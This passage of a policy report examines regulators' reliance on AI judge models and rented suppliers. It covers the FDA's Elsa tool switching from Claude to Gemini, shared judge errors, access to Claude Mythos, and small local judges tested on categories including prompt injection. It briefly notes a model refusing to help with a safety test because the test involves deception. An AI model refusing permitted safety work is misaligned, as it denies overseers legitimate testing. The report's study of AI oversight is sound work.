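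Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. An official asks each judge about a claim and its opposite, such as "the new model refused more often than the old one" and "the new model refused less often". If the two models' refusal rates differ, a judge that accepts both statements must be wrong about one. For models' written answers, this check exposed 30 to 78 percent of the false claims that both judges had accepted. It cannot detect an error when both judges accept the same false claim and reject its opposite.

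### Human samples, planted faults and disclosure

People also make mistakes, but they are less likely than models to make the same ones. By Kohli's measure, human annotators were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice as many as the models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of about 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading developers, and cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Limited human time is therefore best used to review a random sample of the files that every judge model cleared.

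Readers should record which fault they found as well as a score, because a judge that reaches the right score for the wrong reason may get the next case wrong. In Petrova and Burden's study, Claude's scores were within one point of the human average on 84 percent of 50 transcripts. But the listed failings that Claude identified had little overlap with those that people identified, with an F1 score of 0.11.

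A regulator can measure the overlap directly by planting faults. If it planted 100 and both judge models missed the same 12, the true rate of joint misses would plausibly be between 7 and 20 percent. That range excludes the 4 percent expected in the example above if the models' errors were independent. People should write at least some of the faults, because a model that invents them may leave out the kinds that models overlook. The test still covers only faults that somebody thought of, so it cannot replace the human sample.

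Disclosing that the judge and the judged model are related takes the least effort. UK AISI states in its reports that a Claude model judged other Claude models, so readers can see the overlap but can't measure its effect. To measure it, they need each judge's scores for each target, so that they can compare different judges' scores for the same target. One judge's scores for different targets also reflect how good the targets are. When Awuni and colleagues compared each judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, Qwen appeared biased by 16 percentage points and Yi did not appear biased at all. Comparing different judges' support for the same family gave both a bias of 7.6 points.

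*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested 12 models on Indian financial rules and checked their answers with an unrelated model, as well as with human adjudicators. The paper calls the checking model a "cross-model" judge rather than an independent one. An oversight body could use the same term in its reports until it has measured how often its two models are both wrong on the same question.

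## Dependence on the companies that supply the tools

An oversight body can know exactly how often its judge model errs and still lose the model at short notice, because it usually rents the model from a developer. It can depend on developers in four ways:

- Dependence on supply: someone else can withdraw the tool.
- Dependence on terms: the supplier decides what the body may do with the tool.
- Dependence on versions: the supplier changes or retires the model, and this year's results stop being comparable with last year's.
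- Dependence on access: a developer decides which of its models and records the body may examine.

An oversight body that built all its own tools would avoid the problems with supply, terms and versions, but it would still need access to the developer's model.

The clearest case of losing access to a supplier's model comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had to replace the model behind its AI assistant, Elsa, in 2026.

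### Elsa's first year at the FDA

The FDA, which approves drugs and medical devices, gave its AI tool Elsa to all its staff in June 2025. They use it to summarise reports of side effects, compare product labels, review plans for clinical trials and choose sites to inspect. At launch it ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5, according to Law360's *FDA's AI Launch Raises Training And Accuracy Concerns*. Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, said one reviewer had told him that a job that had taken two to three days now took six minutes (Regulatory Focus, 2025).

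When a reviewer asks Elsa a question, software searches the agency's documents for relevant passages and passes them to the language model, which writes an answer from them. Chew and Yang (2026) write in *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini* that the consulting firm Deloitte built the system and tuned its searches and standard instructions to Claude's behavior.

In July 2025 three employees said that Elsa cited studies that do not exist, according to CNN (2025), which also reported that the tool could not access many of the documents needed to review drugs and devices. Engadget's *FDA employees say the agency's Elsa generative AI hallucinates entire studies* quotes one source as saying, "Anything that you don't have time to double-check is unreliable." The FDA's head of AI, Jeremy Walsh, acknowledged the problem, according to The Decoder's *FDA is using an AI system*. The lack of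 access may have caused some of the invented studies, since a model without a source passage can only draw on its training data.

Use of the tool grew anyway. By December 2025 the FDA said more than 70 percent of its staff had used Elsa, and it began offering them AI agents for longer tasks, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA says Agentic AI is used for premarket reviews, inspections, and more*.

### Whether Elsa reviews AI medical devices

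The FDA also decides whether companies may sell medical devices that contain AI. On 2 March 2026, it authorised software that predicts premature births from ultrasound images (Axios, 2026). If reviewers used Elsa on applications for such devices, they would be using one AI model to help judge another.

They probably have, but no public source documents a case. The FDA's device centre, which reviews these products, was one of the two centres that used Elsa most. The FDA also lists reviewing products before sale among the tasks for its newer agents (Mendez, 2025, *FDA Deploys Agentic AI Capabilities for Agency Employees*). But staff choose whether to use the tools, and the FDA does not say which applications they have used them on. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) describes a reviewer using Elsa to assess an implantable surgical device,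 but the example is hypothetical and the device contains no AI.

The device centre also had its own tool, CDRH-GPT. In June 2025 it was still in testing and had problems uploading documents, according to *FDA AI tool slow to overcome shortcomings* in Becker's Hospital Review.

### The order to stop using Claude

On 27 February 2026, President Trump directed US agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026) reported. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude because it feared that the military would use the model for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

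Trump's announcement allowed six months for the change, but the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes the FDA, disabled its staff's general access to Claude the following Monday. An HHS spokesperson told Fierce Biotech that ChatGPT and Google's Gemini remained available (*HHS bans Claude AI tool*). Claude kept working inside Elsa for a while, but Gemini, which Elsa already offered, would become Elsa's main model, according to an internal FDA web page.

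NOTUS's *HHS Tells Employees to Stop Using Anthropic’s Claude* quotes an FDA employee who said Claude Sonnet 4.5 was by far the most useful of the agency's AI tools for reviewing studies, regulatory writing and programming. The FDA had spent a year training reviewers to write instructions for the model, and the employee said the decision to stop using it would "basically wipe out 18 months of efforts". The employee also doubted that Gemini could analyse complex study reports as well as Claude.

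This was one anonymous person's prediction, made as the ban began. The FDA has published no error rates for Elsa on either model, so outsiders cannot tell whether its answers got worse, stayed the same or improved, and the FDA may not be able to tell either.

Chew and Yang, who advise companies that the FDA regulates, argue that if the agency replaced Elsa's model, it would have to rebuild and retest how Elsa finds, interprets and summarises documents. They also warn that if reviewers used both the old and new models on one application, the official record might contain conflicting analyses, which could help a company challenge the decision in court. That risk depends on how much weight reviewers gave to Elsa's output, since a conflicting summary would do little harm to a decision that a reviewer had justified from the original studies. Hogan Lovells' *FDA AI tool Elsa 4.0 and HALO unveiled*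 reports FDA officials as saying that AI currently makes no regulatory decisions.

The FDA appears to have recovered quickly. On 6 May, about nine weeks after the HHS email, it launched Elsa 4.0. By then it had moved Elsa from Claude to Gemini, Athni reports. It had apparently changed cloud providers too, since Axios describes the original tool as running in Amazon's government cloud and the FDA says the new one runs in Google's.

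The new version also connects to a platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's data sources. Staff used to bring documents to Elsa, but now "Elsa sits on top of our data", Walsh said in the FDA's announcement. He expected Elsa to become the main way into the agency's systems. That would make another forced change more disruptive than in March, when the FDA risked losing a useful assistant but its staff could still find their files without it.

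### After the court rulings

The government, not Anthropic, ended the FDA's access to Claude, and Anthropic went to court over the supply-chain designation. In August a federal judge in California ruled that the Pentagon's action was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). But on 25 September, in a separate case about a different rule, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to let the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar its use in Defense Department work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to The Next Web.

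The appeals ruling concerns the Pentagon, so it does not settle what the FDA may use. It is also unclear whether the California ruling would let civilian agencies return to Claude. There is no public evidence that the FDA has done so, and going back would mean retuning Elsa again. Makary, Walsh and the acting chief information officer, who ran the project, had all left by late July. A former FDA official quoted in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* (Bilodeau, 2026) said it was unclear who now leads the agency's AI work.

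The appeals court majority held that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop the model from doing work that the Pentagon considered part of the contract. A regulator that used Claude to examine Anthropic would have more reason to worry, because Anthropic would have a direct interest in the answers. No developer is known to have altered a model to influence its own regulator, but a regulator would find such a change hard to detect because it can see a rented model's output but not the supplier's changes to it.

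### One supplier for many authorities

The FDA's problem could affect many authorities at once, because they tend to choose the same supplier. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's 2026 survey, 69 percent of all respondents and 48 percent of the financial authorities relied on OpenAI's models.

Some authorities the survey counts as users of OpenAI's models may also use others, so at most 48 percent would have no replacement ready. But if OpenAI retired a popular model, perhaps dozens of authorities would have to retest their tools in the same few months, as would many of the banks they supervise.

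The FDA lost its preferred model because of a dispute between the US government and an American developer. A regulator outside the United States that uses the same models could lose them too, and neither it nor its government would have any say in the decision.

### Limits on use and changes of version

Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on surveillance and weapons shows that a supplier may keep its terms even when a very large customer objects. Rules that protect the public from misuse can also stop a testing institute from checking for it, because the institute needs to write things that suppliers normally prohibit, such as requests for malicious software. Earlier examples showed that a provider may block an account that sends too many of these requests, and that a model may refuse to help with a safety test because the test involves deception.

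Version changes are more common and easier to overlook. Elsa ran on Claude Sonnet 3.5 in June 2025, offered Sonnet 4.5 by March 2026 and had moved to Gemini by May. Even two models from one supplier can apply the same law differently. In AIReg-Bench, the test of compliance documents, OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 51 of the 120 excerpts higher than the legal experts did, while GPT-5 scored only 20 higher. A regulator that switched from GPT-4o to GPT-5 in July would judge August filings more strictly than June filings.

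A new judge model can also create a false trend. Suppose a chatbot breaks a rule in 10 percent of conversations in both 2026 and 2027. If the regulator's judge model catches 60 percent of the violations in the first year and its replacement catches 90 percent in the second, the measured rate rises from 6 to 9 percent, even though the chatbot's behavior hasn't changed.

### Who could examine Claude Mythos

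In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic kept the model from general release for this reason, and at first the company decided who could use it. Financial authorities wanted to know what the model could do to banks' computer systems.

Anthropic chose to give access to its Mythos model to the partners in its security programme, Project Glasswing, and to about 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to techpartner.news' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks*. JPMorgan was the only bank Anthropic had named, but Bank of America was reportedly testing the model too, and Morgan Stanley's chief executive said his bank had permission to use it.

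Financial supervisors had to ask others for information about Anthropic's model Mythos. The European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, was gathering information about the model and planned to question banks about their preparations, according to Insurance Journal's *ECB to Quiz Bankers About Risks of Anthropic’s New AI Model* (2026). In May Anthropic reportedly agreed to brief Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, as chair of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors risks to the financial system. Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* (2026) describes meetings in which the company would explain the threats its model posed. Bailey could question Anthropic at these meetings, but a briefing would not let his staff test the answers.

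The US government then placed its own strict restrictions on who could use Mythos. At the end of June, Anthropic said it had permission to release the model to trusted US organisations. The company later began to give Mythos 5 to organisations abroad, while coordinating wider access with the US government. According to a report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext, only a few banks in Britain had access, mostly the UK operations of American lenders. In a speech in the City of London, Bailey again appealed for a more cooperative American approach.

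No financial authority is publicly known to have examined Mythos directly in 2026, though some may have had access without announcing it. On the public record, a few large American banks could try the model on their own systems, while supervisors relied on what Anthropic and the banks told them.

There was good reason to restrict a model that could help criminals break into banks, but that reason applies less to a central bank, which already holds highly sensitive information about the banks it supervises. A central bank might still lack the staff to test such a model well, and it could get much of what it needs from a testing institute. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Mythos Preview, but its published sabotage tests do not cover what a bank supervisor needs to know.

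The supervisors here needed either a legal right to examine the model or an agreement with those who controlled it, and better tools would not have helped. The EU's AI Office has had such a right since August 2026, but a bank supervisor's powers mainly cover banks.

### Running models in-house

The most complete remedy for dependence on suppliers' tools is to run an open-weight model on the oversight body's own computers. Nobody can withdraw or alter that copy, and the developer does not see the questions. FINMA, the Swiss supervisor, already runs its trial inspection tool on its own computers. An oversight body that does this needs equipment and staff to maintain it, and often has to accept lower accuracy.

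In *Who judges the judges?*, Dussert (2026) tested how well very small models can scrutinize AI systems, running everything on one laptop. Dussert built GOVLLM, open-source software in which judge models check a chatbot's answers against legal and security requirements while people are using the chatbot.

The test used 49 examples, each with a user's request and a chatbot's answer. They covered five subjects: transparency, human oversight, privacy, manipulation, and prompt injection, in which someone inserts instructions that override a model's proper ones. For each example, a judge model answered four yes-or-no questions. One question was whether an answer about health, law or money encouraged the user to check with a professional. Dussert compared the models' replies with an answer key based on guidance from French and EU authorities, among other sources, and repeated the test with the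 questions in two other orders.

| Model (developer) | Parameters | Original order | Reversed | Shuffled | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi4-mini (Microsoft) | 3.8 billion | 71.9% | 74.5% | 60.7% | 69.1% |
| gemma3:4b (Google) | 4 billion | 65.8% | 64.1% | 69.1% | 66.3% |
| qwen3:1.7b (Alibaba) | 1.7 billion | 65.3% | 58.2% | 57.1% | 60.2% |
| mistral:7b (Mistral) | 7 billion | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% | 51.5% |

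The Mistral model was almost useless as a judge, since tossing a coin would give 50 percent. In a separate set of tests, its written reasons supported its scores 93 percent of the time, which shows that a judge can be consistent and still be wrong. The best model, phi4-mini, would get about 310 of 1,000 such questions wrong. Its agreement with the key on the privacy questions fell from 77.5 to 52.5 percent when Dussert shuffled their order, even though the chatbot's answers had not changed.

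With only 49 examples, phi4-mini's average could plausibly be off by as much as 13 points in either direction, and Dussert puts the margin for a single subject at 15 to 30 points. Phi4-mini's lead over gemma3 therefore means little, though its lead over the Mistral model is probably real. Independent experts have not yet validated the answer key.

Dussert also assigned each subject to the model that had done best on it, which raised agreement to 72.6 percent. This gain is doubtful because the same 49 examples served both to choose the models and to score the result. Giving the models five worked examples per subject looks more promising. In a preliminary trial, it raised agreement by 5 to 12 points for three of the four models and barely changed it for the fourth. An oversight body could therefore recover some accuracy by having its own staff prepare such examples.

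Dussert tested no large model on the same examples, so GOVLLM does not show how much accuracy a regulator loses by leaving a commercial supplier. AIReg-Bench allows a more direct comparison between two Google models. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which customers can only rent, gave the same score as the legal experts on 72 of the 120 excerpts. Gemma 3, whose parameters anyone can download, matched the experts on 48. Both models date from 2025. Larger open-weight models should narrow the difference, but they need servers rather than a laptop.

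EU law restricts transfers of personal data to other countries but does not ban them, so Dussert goes too far in treating local checking as a legal requirement. Dussert's reason is that sending material to an outside provider may itself break the rules on data protection and transparency. Confidentiality is still a good reason to keep some work in-house. A regulator could use a rented model for ordinary filings and a local one for files about the company that supplies the rented model. It could also keep the local model as a backup.

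A downloaded model keeps any preferences or gaps in knowledge it acquired in training, and all four models in Dussert's test come from companies that develop AI. The developer can no longer change the downloaded copy, however, so the regulator can measure its faults once and rely on the result for longer.

### Second suppliers, fixed versions and contracts

Using a second supplier is a cheaper way to protect against losing a tool. Elsa already included Gemini when the ban came, which is probably why the FDA could keep the assistant running, but its staff's experience with Claude was harder to replace. An oversight body that wants to be ready to switch has to write and test instructions for both models and let staff practise with both, which adds work whenever either supplier releases a new version. Because leading models share many errors, the second model is more useful as a backup than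 as an independent check on the first.

An oversight body can deal with version changes by asking the supplier to keep one version available, but that version's data will become outdated. When Elsa launched in June 2025, its model's public data ended in April 2024, and a senior FDA official told Regulatory Focus that this was a significant limitation. A sensible compromise is to keep the same version throughout an investigation and upgrade afterward.

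Before upgrading, staff can run the old and new models on the same sample of past cases to see how the scores change. Rescoring 1,000 transcripts would cost about £330 at the price the UK's AI Security Institute paid to check 90 transcripts for one kind of statement. People would then need to read the cases where the models disagreed, because a change in scores does not show which model is right.

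Contracts can cover what software cannot. An oversight body could ask for:

- continued use of a version until an investigation ends
- several months' notice before the supplier withdraws a model
- permission to send harmful requests during tests, without losing its account
- a promise that the supplier will not store or read its questions

Suppliers would probably charge for some of this, and a small authority has little bargaining power on its own, but several authorities could negotiate together. Promises would also be hard to enforce, because a customer cannot easily check whether a supplier reads the questions it submits. No promise from Anthropic would have kept Claude in the FDA's Elsa tool, because the US government ended the use of Claude there.

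### Test material in public hands

An oversight body can keep and modify open-source test software, such as Petri or GOVLLM, but it may still have to rent the model that does the judging.

Test cases with known answers may be a better investment, because a regulator could use them to test any model that a supplier offered. Scoring the excerpts in AIReg-Bench took experts roughly 120 hours. A regulator would also need time to write the cases, revise them when the law changes and settle disagreements among the experts.

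A collection like this could have helped the FDA in March 2026. With a few hundred questions from past reviews and answers that experienced reviewers had agreed on, the agency could have found out within days where Gemini did worse than Claude and which instructions needed rewriting. If it had published the results, companies with applications under review would have known whether the change affected them.

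Several regulators could share the cost of a collection of test cases, but they would have to keep part of it secret so that developers could not train their models on it. Secrecy is difficult with a rented model, since every test sends the cases to the supplier. A regulator could try out most of its instructions on published cases and save the secret ones for the final choice between models, replacing some of them after each use.
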